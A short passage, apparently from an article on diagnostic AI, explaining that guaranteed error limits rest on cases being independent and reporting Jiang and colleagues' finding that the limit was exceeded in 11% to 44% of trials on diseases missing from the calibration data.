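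Even these figures depend on cases being independent, but a system that recognizes a disease in one patient will probably recognize it in the next patient who has it. Jiang and colleagues estimate that about 940 of their ultra-rare cases, which covered 207 diseases, provided only as much information as 268 to 322 independent cases. Clinics will also regularly see diseases that are missing from their own records. When Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on diseases missing from the data used to set the threshold, the error rate exceeded the guaranteed limit in 11% to 44% of trials, depending on the target.
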